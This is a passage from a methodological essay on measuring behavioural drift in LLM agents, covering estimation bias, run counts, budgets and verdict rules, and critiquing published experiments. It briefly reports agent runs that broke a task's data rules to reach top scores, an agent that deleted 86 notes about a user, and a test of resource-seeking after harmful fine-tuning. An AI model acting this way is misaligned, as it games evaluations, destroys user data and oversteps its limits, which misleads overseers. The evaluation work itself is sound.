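| 80 | −0.05 | 18 steps |

In every row the implied relaxation time is about a fifth of the length of the run. A random walk gives a relaxation time of that size on average. To check for this, an analyst can repeat the estimate on the first half of the run. In a random walk the estimate tends to double when the run doubles, while in a settled process it levels off.

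Some random walks look much more settled than the average one. For series of 100 readings fitted with an intercept, van Giersbergen quotes a threshold of −13.7 for n × b, which means one random walk in twenty gives a slope below −0.137. That slope implies a relaxation time of less than seven steps, so even a fairly fast apparent return in a 100-step run can be due to chance.

Statisticians can correct the bias, but the correction doesn't make a short series informative. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, simulated series with known values of φ and fitted curves that turn a biased estimate into a corrected one. For series of 15 readings, their curves turn estimates above 0.5 into values close to 1, so an estimate that seems to show a disturbance halving at every step is compatible with almost no pull. At this length, the correction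 cut the average bias from −0.080 to −0.0015 but raised the typical error of a single estimate from 0.26 to 0.29, because it increased the scatter. Their software covers series of 10 to 50 readings, so a conversation of eight turns is too short for it.

### Measuring more often doesn't lengthen the run

Measuring an agent after every sentence or tool call can turn a short run into a long series of readings. In *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, Perron and Shiller (1984) examined the effect of more frequent readings for economic data. They tabulated the power of several tests, meaning the chance of detecting a pull that exists, for samples that covered the same span of time with different numbers of readings. Over a substantial range of cases, the power of two of the tests depended more on the span than on the number of readings.

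For example, suppose the coding assistant completes 100 tasks with φ = 0.95, and the analyst tests for a pull by comparing n × b with the threshold of −13.7. The true slope of −0.05 contributes −5 and the bias contributes about −4, so n × b is typically about −9 and the test usually fails to detect the pull.

If the analyst takes ten readings during each task, there are 1,000 pairs, but a deviation shrinks by only 0.5% between readings. The true slope again contributes about −5 and the bias about −4, so the typical result is still −9, and the threshold hardly changes. If the assistant completes 1,000 tasks instead, the typical result is −54. The test needs about 200 tasks, or ten relaxation times, to have a roughly even chance of detecting the pull.

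Extra readings can even weaken a test. Perron and Shiller also tried a runs test, which counts unbroken streaks of changes in one direction, and found that its power fell rapidly once the number of readings passed a certain point. This is probably because the change between two very close readings is nearly all noise, so its direction carries little information about the pull.

Taking more readings within a fixed span doesn't remove the bias either. *Bias in the Estimation of the Mean Reversion Parameter* notes this for standard estimates of the pull in a continuous-time version of the pulled-back process. By the formula above, the bias for φ near 1 is about −4/n per reading. A span of T steps with k readings per step has n = kT readings, so the biases over one step add up to about −4/T, whatever k is. For a 50-step run, the estimate therefore includes a spurious pull of about 8% per step,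 which is more than the assistant's real pull of 5%.

Finer sampling can also make unrelated series seem connected. *Understanding Regressions with Observations Collected at High Frequency over Long Span* (Chang, Lu and Park, 2025) proves that a standard test statistic in a regression grows without limit if the interval between readings shrinks fast enough relative to the growth of the span. For example, an analyst who took a reading from every sentence and regressed the assistant's comment share on the length of its notes could get a highly significant result even if the two were unrelated.

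Frequent readings still help to catch brief excursions that one reading per task would miss, and they give a better estimate of the step variance.

### Eight turns of conversation

Dongre and colleagues provide the best case for studying these problems in language models, because they drew conclusions about long-run levels from short conversations. At each turn, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tested model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1.

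In their first task, a model rewrote a passage for eight turns. Its instructions required exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. Each turn added a request that conflicted with these rules, such as making the text more conversational or adding a personal anecdote, and the requests became stronger. In one set of runs, the researchers restated the rules at turns 3 and 6. In one example with a 130-word limit, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 170 and then 160 words, and dropped back to 125 after a reminder.

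The second task used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about shopping and flights. The tested models played the customer, who has a goal and a personality, while the tool-using agent's replies stayed fixed. The results therefore concern drift in simulated customers, not in the agents that serve them. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model, and raised a judge model's ratings by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

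Dongre and colleagues conclude that divergence settles at stable levels set by noise instead of growing without limit, and that reminders lower those levels. Much of the support comes from their fitted slopes b, which range from −0.957 to −2.444 across three models with and without reminders.

The number of readings behind each slope matters a great deal here, and the paper's rank correlations between level and change give a clue to it. A rank correlation over n pairs without ties is

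1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1))

where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. S is always even, so with seven pairs the correlation can only take values 1/28 apart. The six published correlations (−0.321, −0.893, −0.750, −0.536, −0.893 and −0.821) are all among these values. For numbers that could fall anywhere, this would be an extraordinary coincidence. The likely explanation is that the researchers first averaged the conversations into one eight-turn series for each model and condition, and then fitted each line to its seven changes. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't state it. The fitted levels for the Llama models, between 14.8 and 20.4, also match the rewriting task and not the averages of 6 to 7 in τ-bench.

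If the inference is right, the slopes should be compared with different values. With seven pairs, the average slope is −0.53 for a random walk and −1.14 for scatter with no memory (the true −1 plus a bias of −1/7). The median of the six published slopes is −1.15. They fit memoryless scatter, which involves no gradual pull, better than they fit a random walk, although slopes from so few pairs vary widely.

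One unusual turn can produce such a slope. A series that is flat except for one high reading in the middle gives a line with a slope of −1.17 through its seven pairs, because it rises once from the usual level and falls once from the high one. Something like this may have happened in GPT-4.1's fit without reminders, where the largest residual is 5.8 and the estimated resting level is only 1.8. Turn 8 supplies one of the seven changes, and Dongre and colleagues report that all their models changed their behaviour at that turn, when the requests had become impossible to reconcile with the rules.

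The slope of −2.444, for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, conflicts with the interpretation because it makes the fitted equation unstable. A divergence one unit from the supposed resting level of 17.6 would be 13 units away after seven turns. The researchers' bound on how far divergence can stay from its resting level requires deviations to shrink at each turn, as they do in the other five fits.

The reminders also complicate the fits. If divergence drops after a reminder and then rises again, this produces a negative relation between level and change, whatever the model would have done without reminders. The estimated level for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although the text describes a consistent downward shift. The τ-bench results are better evidence that reminders help, but a reminder could also lower the divergence of a model that was drifting at random. To tell whether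 the model was drifting or bounded, the researchers would have to stop the reminders and see whether divergence rose back to its former level, which takes more than the few turns left after turn 7.

Dongre and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their slope by bootstrapping: they repeatedly drew a new sample from their own conversations and fitted the line again. They report that the resulting 95% intervals contained only negative slopes. They are also appropriately modest in their claims. They call their bound "interpretive", present the model as a way to organise what they observed, and say they do not claim it describes all language models or settings.

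But the bootstrap doesn't correct the bias. Every new sample contains series of the same length, so a random walk would also give mostly negative slopes. To rule out a random walk, the intervals would have to exclude −0.53, not just 0. The same text describes all six rank correlations as below −0.7, but two of them are −0.321 and −0.536.

The plain averages are more persuasive than the fits. Divergence didn't rise steadily over the turns in either task, even though the conflicting requests in the first task grew stronger. This is decent evidence against fast, directed drift within about eight turns. But separate conversations could still have been spreading apart while their average stayed level, and the average might not stay level for 80 turns.

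### Exits that a quiet run can't rule out

A run can also be too short to contain a rare event. If an agent has a probability p of leaving its usual region at each step, the chance that it stays for n steps is (1 − p)^n. The highest exit rate that a quiet run leaves open at 95% confidence is the p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 50 steps without an exit, the exit rate could still be as high as about 6% per step. At that rate, an agent exits after about 17 steps on average. The table combines this limit with the minimum of five relaxation times.

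| Horizon (steps) | Longest relaxation time that fits five times | Exit rate per step not ruled out by one quiet run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 steps | 31% |
| 30 | 6 steps | 9.5% |
| 50 | 10 steps | 5.8% |
| 80 | 16 steps | 3.7% |
| 300 | 60 steps | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 200 steps | 0.3% |

Most of the experiments on language models fall in the first four rows, from the eight-turn rewriting task to Kaplanski's extended runs of 80 steps. All of these runs are too short for the assistant's relaxation time of 19.5 steps. The 300-step program loops of Gurkan and colleagues are long enough, but they had no tools or goals.

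Deployed agents can run for much longer than 80 steps. An agent that takes an action every 30 seconds reaches step 80 after 40 minutes and step 960 after eight hours. With an exit rate of 0.5% per step, two thirds of 80-step tests would show no exit, but fewer than 1% of eight-hour runs would.

The calculation assumes a constant exit rate, but an agent's exit rate will often change during a run. In Kaplanski's main setting, the program deletes no text until the transcript is full, after about 20 steps. The agent that deleted 86 of its notes about a user did so after session 24. A thousand tests of 20 sessions each would have missed such a deletion if it could only happen once the notebook had grown large enough. Experimenters can reduce this risk by listing the events that change what the agent remembers, such as deleting old text, summarising the history or cleaning up the notes, and making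 the run long enough to include each several times.

### Steps, tokens, sessions or memory writes?

A relaxation time means little without its unit. If the assistant has φ = 0.95 per task and the analyst takes a reading every five tasks, φ between readings is 0.95⁵, or 0.77. The relaxation time is then 3.9 readings, which is still 19.5 tasks. Someone who compared this 0.77 with another agent's per-task φ of 0.95, without converting them to the same unit, would wrongly conclude that the assistant returns to its average much faster.

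Converting steps to tokens is harder when the number of tokens per step varies between set-ups. Kaplanski's 30 replies of about 600 characters each come to roughly 4,500 tokens. In the trading experiment of Arike and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used over 90,000 tokens in the 64 steps it spent on the first goal. The second run is about twice as long in steps and 20 times as long in tokens. Which comparison matters depends on whether drift accumulates with each step or with each token.

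If the drift accumulates in the visible text, tokens are the natural unit of run length, because they determine when old text drops out and how much new text the model has added. Clearing the context at the end of a session ends this kind of drift, so ten short sessions can't replace one long one. If the drift accumulates in stored notes, the number of writes matters more than the number of tokens, model calls or hours. Suppose the assistant makes 30 model calls per task and rewrites its notes once at the end. Forty tasks then contain 1,200 calls but only 40 rewrites. If the notes lose 5% of their deviation at each rewrite, those 40 rewrites cover about two relaxation times.

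Sessions are a suitable unit when an agent loads its notes only at the start of each one, since a changed note can't affect its behaviour until the next session. Hours and days matter mainly for outside changes, such as a provider's update to the model or a colleague's edits to the code.

An experiment can show whether to measure a run's length in writes or in tasks. Two groups of copies could do the same tasks, with one group rewriting its notes after every task and the other after every fifth task. If the variance across copies grows at the same rate per write in both groups, the rewriting causes the drift, and the run should include enough writes. If it grows at the same rate per task, the drift comes from something that happens in every task, and rewriting the notes less often will not slow it down.

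## How many runs are needed?

A longer run gives any pull toward a bounded pattern more time to show, but measuring how far copies of an agent spread apart requires running many copies. Twenty runs are plenty for some comparisons, while others need several hundred. Taking more readings within each run can't make up for having too few runs.

### Counting observations

Suppose ten copies of the coding assistant each complete 100 tasks, and we measure the comment share once per task. This gives 1,000 readings, but the variance across copies at task 50 comes from only ten of them. The readings at tasks 49 and 51 add little information because they come from the same ten copies and are nearly the same as those at task 50. The independent unit is therefore the run, and an analyst who treats each step as independent will report confidence intervals that are far too narrow.

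Runs can also depend on each other, because copies that start from the same prompt or saved state share whatever is unusual about it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar effect in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. When he allowed for the shared passages, the standard error of the average score rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

If N runs come in groups of m, and differences between groups account for a share ρ of the total variance, then for estimating an average

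effective number of runs = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The share ρ is called the *intraclass correlation*. With four runs from each of 50 opening texts and ρ = 0.5, the 200 runs provide as much information as 80 independent ones.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ for agents that answered the same questions many times, in most cases 64. ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the test. Yet one of the standard-error formulas they recommend treats every answer as independent. With 64 answers per question and ρ = 0.5, that formula's standard error is 5.7 times too small for predicting the score on other questions.

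The remedy is to resample whole groups. The analyst draws groups at random with replacement, keeps all the runs in each, recalculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. Kaplan (2026) does this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* to test whether fine-tuning (further training on new examples) has changed a model's behaviour. He puts each question in six wordings and always draws the six together. If several saved states come from the same prompt, the analyst should draw whole prompts.

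The number of groups then limits the precision. Kaplanski resamples whole families of opening texts, which is appropriate for conclusions about other kinds of text. But he has only five families, which allow only 126 different draws of five with replacement, so the resulting intervals are rough.

### How much do identical runs differ?

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make runs identical. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt to two small models 20 or 30 times. Word overlap in the table is the number of distinct words two outputs share, divided by the total number of distinct words across both.

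| Model | Temperature | Distinct outputs as a share of runs | Average word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

Nicholson treats the share of distinct outputs as roughly the chance that a second call gives a new answer. But this share depends on the number of runs. Even if every output is identical, it is 0.05 for 20 runs and 0.03 for 30. The share of output pairs that differ would not have this dependence. Outputs that differ by only a comma also count as distinct, so these figures measure how rarely the exact wording repeats rather than how widely behaviour varies.

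In another condition, Nicholson fed each answer into the next prompt. At temperature 0.7, the average overlap for gpt-4o-mini rose from 0.52 to 0.71. This overlap measures movement within one run, not the distance between runs.

Rounding in the computer's arithmetic is one reason outputs differ at temperature 0. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (April 2026), Islam, Villarreal and colleagues changed the numbers that encode a prompt by about the size of a rounding error. Most of the changes vanished inside the model, but a few caused sudden jumps in its final hidden state. The researchers also constructed a near-tie between two possible next tokens and tried a fine grid of tiny changes around it. About 16% of neighbouring points on the grid favoured different tokens. These experiments help explain how identical runs begin to separate, but they tested single predictions, so they don't measure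 how far agents then spread apart.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports ten runs of each set-up on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the same set-up. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce this variation and only made the runs diverge later. For one model, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56.

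An average over 500 tasks hides most of the variation on any single task, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied one task in depth in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). Agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and each of six combinations of agent software and model made 52 attempts. The score was the chance that the finished program rates a late flight as more likely to be late than a punctual one. A typical combination's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the six averages lay within 0.0095 of each other. When the researchers compared two combinations that used the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher in 28% to 44% of cases.

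A simple check on any such analysis is to compare a set-up with itself. Kaplan did this for 40 versions of his models, and the 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. An analyst can split undisturbed agent runs into two random halves, keeping groups whole, and check that the method finds no difference between them.

### Runs for measuring spread

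A variance estimated from n independent runs with roughly bell-shaped values has

relative standard error ≈ √(2/(n − 1))

The standard error of the estimated variance is 32% of the true variance with 20 runs and 14% with 100. In the earlier example with φ = 0.95, the variance across runs at step 10 is 6.6 with the pull and 10 in a random walk. With 20 runs, the standard errors are 2.1 and 3.2. A random walk will give an estimate between 4.7 and 17.3 in 95% of experiments, so an estimate near 6.6 does not rule it out. If the pull is real, 20 runs have only a 19% chance of ruling out the random walk at step 10. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 90 runs.

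At step 50, the variance is 50 for random walkers and 10.2 for pulled-back copies. An estimate from 20 random walkers nearly always falls between 23 and 87, while one from 20 pulled-back copies nearly always falls between 5 and 18. The ranges no longer overlap, and 20 pulled-back copies have a 99.9% chance of ruling out the random walk.

These figures assume that extreme runs are rare and that the analyst knows the step variance, which can usually be estimated quite well from the one-step changes. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the task's rules on using data, including the seven highest-scoring runs. Including those ten runs raised the typical standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133, a 55% increase in variance. A sample of 20 runs would have about an even chance of including none like these. For values with long tails, the relative standard error becomes √(2/(n − 1)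 + κ/n), where κ is the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. At κ = 6, the value for an exponential distribution, 20 runs give a standard error of 64%.

### Runs for finding basins

If a basin attracts a share s of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − s)^n. For a 5% share and 20 runs, this is 0.95^20, or about 36%. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 runs if the basin's share is 1%.

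A single run that ends in an unusual place could be an outlier, so an analyst would want several there before calling it a basin. If 5% of runs end in a basin, the analyst needs 124 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least three there.

The runs should also come from different starting states. Suppose an experimenter makes five runs from each of 20 starts. If the start completely determines the end, the experimenter has a 36% chance of missing a 5% basin, the same as with one run from each start. If every run has a 5% chance of ending there, whatever its start, the chance of missing it is 0.6%. Nobody knows in advance which case applies, so it is safer to plan by the number of starts than by the total number of runs.

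### Runs for comparing averages and restart rates

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. For the averages of two groups of n runs, this gives

n ≈ 2 × 2.8² × sd²/gap² ≈ 16 sd²/gap²

where sd is the standard deviation between runs and gap is the difference to detect. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use this formula to estimate that separating their agents on a single model would take 39 to 113 runs of each. Because gap is squared, detecting half the difference takes four times as many runs.

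A restart test often compares two rates, such as the share of disturbed runs that switch cluster and the stochastic floor. A rate p has variance p(1 − p), so

n ≈ 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a 50% switching rate and a 35% floor, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4775/0.0225, or about 166 runs per group. A slightly more exact version gives 170. With 50 runs per group, as in Kaplanski's smaller experiments, the switching rate would have to reach about 63% for an 80% chance of detection.

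Each comparison involves two runs, so 170 comparisons for the disturbed group and another 170 for the floor would take 680 runs if every comparison used its own pair. The experimenter can instead make three copies of each saved state, disturb one, and compare it with one of the others. Comparing the two undisturbed copies then gives the floor. This takes 510 runs, plus those that produced the saved states, and the analysis must keep each trio together.

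If branching just before the disturbance lowered the floor from 35% to 5%, detecting a 15-point rise would take about 75 comparisons per group instead of 170. Measuring distance instead of counting switches can reduce the number of runs needed much further. In the earlier example, where the push was 10 units, about ten copies per group are enough to tell the pull from a random walk at step 10.

### Dividing a fixed budget

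An experimenter who can run 1,000 steps in total could split them into 100 short runs or a few long ones. The table gives the chance of ruling out a random walk using the variance at the last step, again with φ = 0.95.

| Runs | Steps per run | Chance of ruling out a random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 20 | 98% |
| 20 | 50 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 200 | 95% |

The best choice here is 20 runs of about two and a half relaxation times each. Shorter runs end before the two variances are far apart, and with only five runs the variance estimate is too rough. A weaker pull would favour longer runs. But 20 runs are too few to find small basins, so counting attractors as well requires a larger budget.

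Steps may also differ in cost. If the agent rereads a growing transcript at every step, a 50-step run reads nearly five times as much text as five 10-step runs, although providers may charge less for text they have recently processed. Cost also depends on the agent software. In one comparison on the flight-delay task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka put the cost of a run with the same model at $0.08 with the program pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. At those prices, 680 runs would cost $54 with pi and $1,265 with Claude Code.

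For choosing between more starting states and more runs from each, Mustahsan and colleagues give a useful formula. With n starts and T runs from each,

variance of the overall average = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

where σ_b² is the variance between starts and σ_w² the variance between runs from one start. A fixed budget fixes nT, so only the first term can change, and more starts always reduce it. If σ_b² is five times σ_w², 100 starts with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 starts with 40 runs each. That ratio is higher than any implied by the correlations they measured, but even at the lowest, 0.30, the reduction is 61%.

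For a fixed total number of runs, one run per start would give the most precise average, but we couldn't then separate the effect of the start from random variation between runs. Two to four runs per start is a reasonable compromise. Miller works through a case in which the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with answering each question once, answering twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and answering four times cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

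Branching saves the most tasks when the early part of a run is long and the test afterwards is short. Suppose the assistant takes 100 tasks to settle and the test lasts 20. Forty separate runs would take 4,800 tasks. Making 40 copies of one settled run would take 900, but all the copies would share one history. Making eight copies of each of five settled runs would take 1,300 and show whether the result depends on the history. Separate runs are still needed to estimate what share of runs settles into each pattern, or how far runs spread apart from the beginning.

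A small pilot can provide the variances for these calculations, but a variance estimated from ten runs has a standard error of 47%, so it is safer to plan for a larger variance than the pilot gives. The smallest difference worth detecting should be based on the decision at stake. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that their own run counts are optimistically low because they chose the largest gaps after seeing the data.

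### Other prompts and other models

With a single prompt, n is 1 in the formula above, so the σ_b² term stays at full size no matter how many runs the experimenter adds. A thousand runs can give a very precise estimate of an agent's behaviour on that prompt but still a poor prediction of its behaviour on another.

Results may not carry over to other models either. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3, the average score rose by 0.0152 with the agent program pi but by only 0.0055 with another, OpenCode. Of the three programs they tested, pi went from the lowest average to the highest. They describe this comparison as exploratory, and some of the gaps are small, but nobody could have predicted the new order from the 52 runs of each program on the first model.

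A single setting can matter just as much. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and asked it questions to test whether it would seek resources it didn't need. With reasoning on, the model gave the acceptable answer about 1 percentage point less often than a version trained only on correct advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the difference was 30 points. Asking more questions with reasoning on would only have measured the small difference more precisely.

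To draw conclusions about models in general, researchers have to treat each model as a group and sample enough models, because 500 runs on each of two models provide only two observations at the model level.

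## When do the measurements justify a verdict?

No single measurement can show whether an agent settles or wanders, because each gives similar results for at least two kinds of behaviour. The table shows what to expect from four tests when the runs are long enough and the readings stay well inside the limits of the scale. Within a column, patterns with the same letter are hard to tell apart.

| Pattern | Spread across copies of one start | Movement within a run | Where runs from different starts end | Gap after a push |
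|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attractor | Rises, then levels off (A) | Rises, then levels off (A) | In one region (A) | Closes gradually (A) |
| Several attractors | Rises, then levels off (A) | Rises, then levels off (A) | In a few separate regions (B) | Closes after a small push (A) |
| Rare jumps | Level until runs start to jump (A) | Level until the run jumps (A) | In a few separate regions (B) | Closes after a small push (A) |
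| Diffusion | Keeps growing (B) | Grows in proportion to the lag | Starting differences remain (C) | Stays open (B) |
| Directed drift | Keeps growing (B) | Grows faster than the lag | Starting differences remain (C) | Stays open (B) |
| Memoryless scatter | At full height from the first step | At full height from lag 1 | In one region (A) | Closes at the next step |

Measuring movement within runs and using a range of starting states can together distinguish most of the rows in the table. The rows for several attractors and for rare jumps have the same letter in every column, so only longer runs can tell them apart.

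Some behaviour gives misleading results in several columns at once. If all runs stay close to a shared moving level, the spread between them levels off, the starting state stops mattering and the effects of pushes die away, just as with one attractor. The drift shows up in movement within a run and in a plot of the average over all runs against time. A free walk that has reached the ceiling of an embedding space matches the first row in all four columns, so the analyst must also compare the plateau with the measured ceiling. If the readings are further apart than the relaxation time, an attractor looks like memoryless scatter.

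### A published rule that a random walk might pass

Kaplanski's decision rule has four criteria. A loop that meets three counts as "attractor-like", and one that meets all four counts as a strong attractor.

- The run's position just before the end predicts its late cluster with at least 70% accuracy.
- The run revisits earlier positions, or stays in one cluster, clearly more than comparison data do. The comparison is the same run with its steps shuffled or, where possible, a run without feedback.
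- Recurrence falls in the same class (high, middle or low) under at least two of three embedding models.
- Late in the run, the loop contracts, alternates between two states, collapses into near-repetition, or returns after leaving a region.

It is good practice to set thresholds like these before looking at the results, but a random walk could meet the first three criteria. It moves so little in its last steps that its position predicts its final cluster. It also stays in one cluster longer than a shuffled copy of itself, and shuffling is the only comparison available for Kaplanski's dialogue loops. The embedding models may well all show low recurrence for the random walk, and that consistency would satisfy the third criterion.

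A random walk might even meet the fourth condition, which counts a loop as contracting if its late "ensemble-spread exponent" is at most 0.015 per step. If this exponent is the growth rate of the logarithm of the distance between runs, its value for a random walk is about 1/(2t) at step t, because the distance grows as the square root of time. This value is below 0.015 after step 33, and the longest standard loops ran for 40 steps.

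The rule also counts a missing measurement as a failure, except where the measurement is impossible by design. A loop that nobody has fully tested can therefore get the same label as one that failed its tests.

### Trying the method on known cases

Before using a rule like this, an analyst can check how often it is right by simulating random walks and pulled-back processes with the planned number of runs and steps, applying the whole analysis to them, and counting the correct verdicts.

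For a single score with bell-shaped noise and a known step variance, we can calculate the answer without simulation. Suppose there are 20 copies. The analyst rules out a random walk if the variance across copies is lower than in 97.5% of sets of 20 random walks, and rules out a pull with φ = 0.95 if the variance is higher than in 97.5% of sets of 20 copies with that pull. If exactly one process remains, that is the verdict.

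| Steps per run | True process | Right | Wrong | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random walk | 30% | 2.5% | 67% |
| 10 | Pulled back | 19% | 2.5% | 79% |
| 20 | Random walk | 74% | 2.5% | 23% |
| 20 | Pulled back | 60% | 2.5% | 37% |
| 50 | Random walk | 97.5% | under 1% | 2% |
| 50 | Pulled back | 97.5% | under 1% | 2% |

If each run lasts ten steps, most experiments would end without a verdict, and about 12% of the verdicts on pulled-back copies would be wrong. An analyst who sees this table before the experiment will plan longer runs.

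Testing the embedding model requires texts with known behaviour, because simulated numbers don't pass through it. A program could start with a document of 20 sentences and, at each step, replace the sentence at a random position with one drawn from a large pool. After t steps, an average of 0.95^t of the original sentences remain, and nothing restores the others. In a second version, half of the replacements restore the original sentence at that position. The document then settles at about half original sentences and returns to that level after any edit. A sound analysis should find that only the second version levels off below the ceiling. The size of each step depends on the number of sentences, so the document's length can be chosen to match the agent's step size.

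### Two precedents

Physicists have used a similar check for decades. In *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992) tested whether irregular data came from a nonlinear system or from noise. They chose an uninteresting explanation, simulated many *surrogate* series that fit it, and calculated the same statistic on the real and simulated series. They rejected the explanation if the real value differed too much from the simulated values. *Surrogate time series*, a review of the method, describes the aim as finding the least interesting explanation that the data can't rule out. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) points out that the surrogates should be as long as the real series, because short series cause severe problems of their own.

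The dull explanations that Theiler and colleagues chose don't suit agents, though. The simplest is that the readings are independent draws, which an analyst can imitate by shuffling the series. Rejecting it shows only that the series has some memory, and a random walk has a lot of memory too. Another common kind of surrogate keeps the correlations between readings at every lag. These surrogates can't separate a pull from a random walk, because the two differ precisely in those correlations. Theiler and colleagues also list the pulled-back process, but not the random walk, because they deal only with *stationary* series, whose statistical properties stay the same over time. An analyst studying agents has to add the random walk as a separate explanation.

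They also give two pieces of advice that apply directly here. The first is to rank the real value among the simulated ones, which is more robust than counting standard deviations. For 20 random walkers at step 50, the variance across copies averages 50 with a standard deviation of 16. A measured value of 10.2 is about 2.5 standard deviations below that average, which suggests odds of one in 140, but only about one in 10,000 sets of 20 random walks come out that narrow. The second concerns the number of statistics tested, because with ten independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

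Evolutionary biologists have debated the same two processes. A trait such as body size may wander at random along the branches of a family tree or be pulled towards an optimum. In *A cautionary note on the use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck models*, Cooper, Thomas and colleagues (2015) simulated traits that only wandered, on 1,000 trees of each size and shape, and applied the usual significance test. The test should wrongly detect a pull in 5% of cases. With 25 species it did so in about 10%, and in 19% when new species had appeared at a rapidly rising rate. Half of the published studies they surveyed had 58 species or fewer.

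Measurement error made the test much more likely to favour a pull that did not exist. When independent noise was added with a variance of 5% of what a trait accumulates over the whole tree, the test favoured a pull in 32% of trees with 25 species, 81% with 100 and 100% with 500. Strictly, it is correct to reject a pure random walk here, because the data also contain noise. But the trait still has no pull, and more data only makes the analyst more confident that it does. When a test for an agent is checked on data with a known answer, those data should therefore include the rater's errors.

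Grabowski, Pienaar and colleagues (2023), in *A Cautionary Note on “A Cautionary Note”*, replied that the problem is relying on significance alone. They repeated the simulations without measurement error, 50 times per setting, and estimated the half-life, the time in which a deviation halves. They counted a result as a clear mistake only if both the estimate and the upper end of its interval were shorter than the history of the tree. This happened in 0% to 4% of runs, while the significance test was wrong in 2% to 16%. In the worst setting, the test wrongly indicated a pull in eight runs, but in seven of these the upper end of the interval was longer than the tree's history. The team also found that including measurement error in the fitted model reduces the problem it causes.

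Their objection is persuasive. A pull whose half-life exceeds the observed period is nearly the same as a random walk, so a firm choice between the two labels often means little. It is more useful to report an estimate of the relaxation time with its uncertainty interval. Simulation is still needed, because both the estimate and its interval can be wrong when the series is short.

### When the verdict should be "undetermined"

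Any one of these conditions is enough to withhold a verdict:

- The interval for the relaxation time stretches from well below the horizon to beyond it.
- The data show a pull, but the run is shorter than five estimated relaxation times.
- The estimated relaxation time keeps growing as the analyst includes more of the run.
- The conclusion changes with the embedding model, the length of the window or the number of clusters.
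- The plateau is not clearly below the ceiling.
- The tests point to different rows of the table of patterns.
- In the known-answer check, more than about one verdict in twenty is wrong.

A verdict of "undetermined" should include what the data do exclude. For example, the eight-turn conversations of Dongre and colleagues count against fast directed drift but are too short to show whether a slow pull exists. A verdict of "wandering" should likewise be limited to the period observed, since no experiment can exclude a pull that takes much longer than the runs.

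### Changes that come from outside the agent

A clear pattern may have a different cause from the one the experimenter has in mind. A control removes or changes one suspected cause and keeps the others the same. Kaplanski used one to investigate the dip in persistence at 2,000 tokens. His long inserts joined different texts together, which might have caused the dip, so he repeated a single text instead. Persistence at 1,500, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens was then 44%, 32% and 40%. The dip remained, so the mixture of texts had not caused it.

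Changes in the tasks or the environment can look like drift in the agent. If a coding assistant's later tasks involve more complicated code, the share of comments in its code may rise with no change in its habits. When all copies get the same tasks in the same order, this effect shifts their average, which looks like directed drift, but doesn't add to the spread between them. Giving each copy the same tasks in its own random order spreads the complicated tasks across the run, so a trend that persists can't come from the order. Shuffling also makes the spread harder to measure, because differences between tasks add to the differences between copies. An experimenter therefore needs one group with a fixed order to measure spread and another with shuffled orders to check for a trend.

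Running copies of the assistant with frozen memory helps show how much of a change comes from its notes. The program restores these copies' original notes before every task, so they can read notes but never build on their own changes. It must also restore the code, since the assistant picks up habits from code it wrote earlier. If the comment share rises from 20 to 26 in ordinary copies and from 20 to 25 in frozen ones, at most about one of the six points comes from the notes, and the rest comes from the tasks, the tools or the model.

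**The provider updates the model.** The experimenter can prevent this by using a dated model version or running the model on their own computers. If neither is possible, they can start some copies a week later than others. A change in every copy on the same date, whatever task each has reached, suggests an update or another outside event, while a change in every copy at task 40, whatever the date, suggests the agent or its tasks are the cause. The frozen copies also help, because an update would affect them but a change in the notes would not.

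**Old text drops out of the context.** In Kaplanski's main loop, the transcript was full after about 20 steps, so any change around then could be due to the deletion of old text. Repeating some runs with twice the memory delays the deletion to about step 40. If the change also moves to about step 40, the context-update rule is responsible. The behaviour may still be stable, but the verdict then applies to the model with that rule and would not apply to a version with a longer memory.

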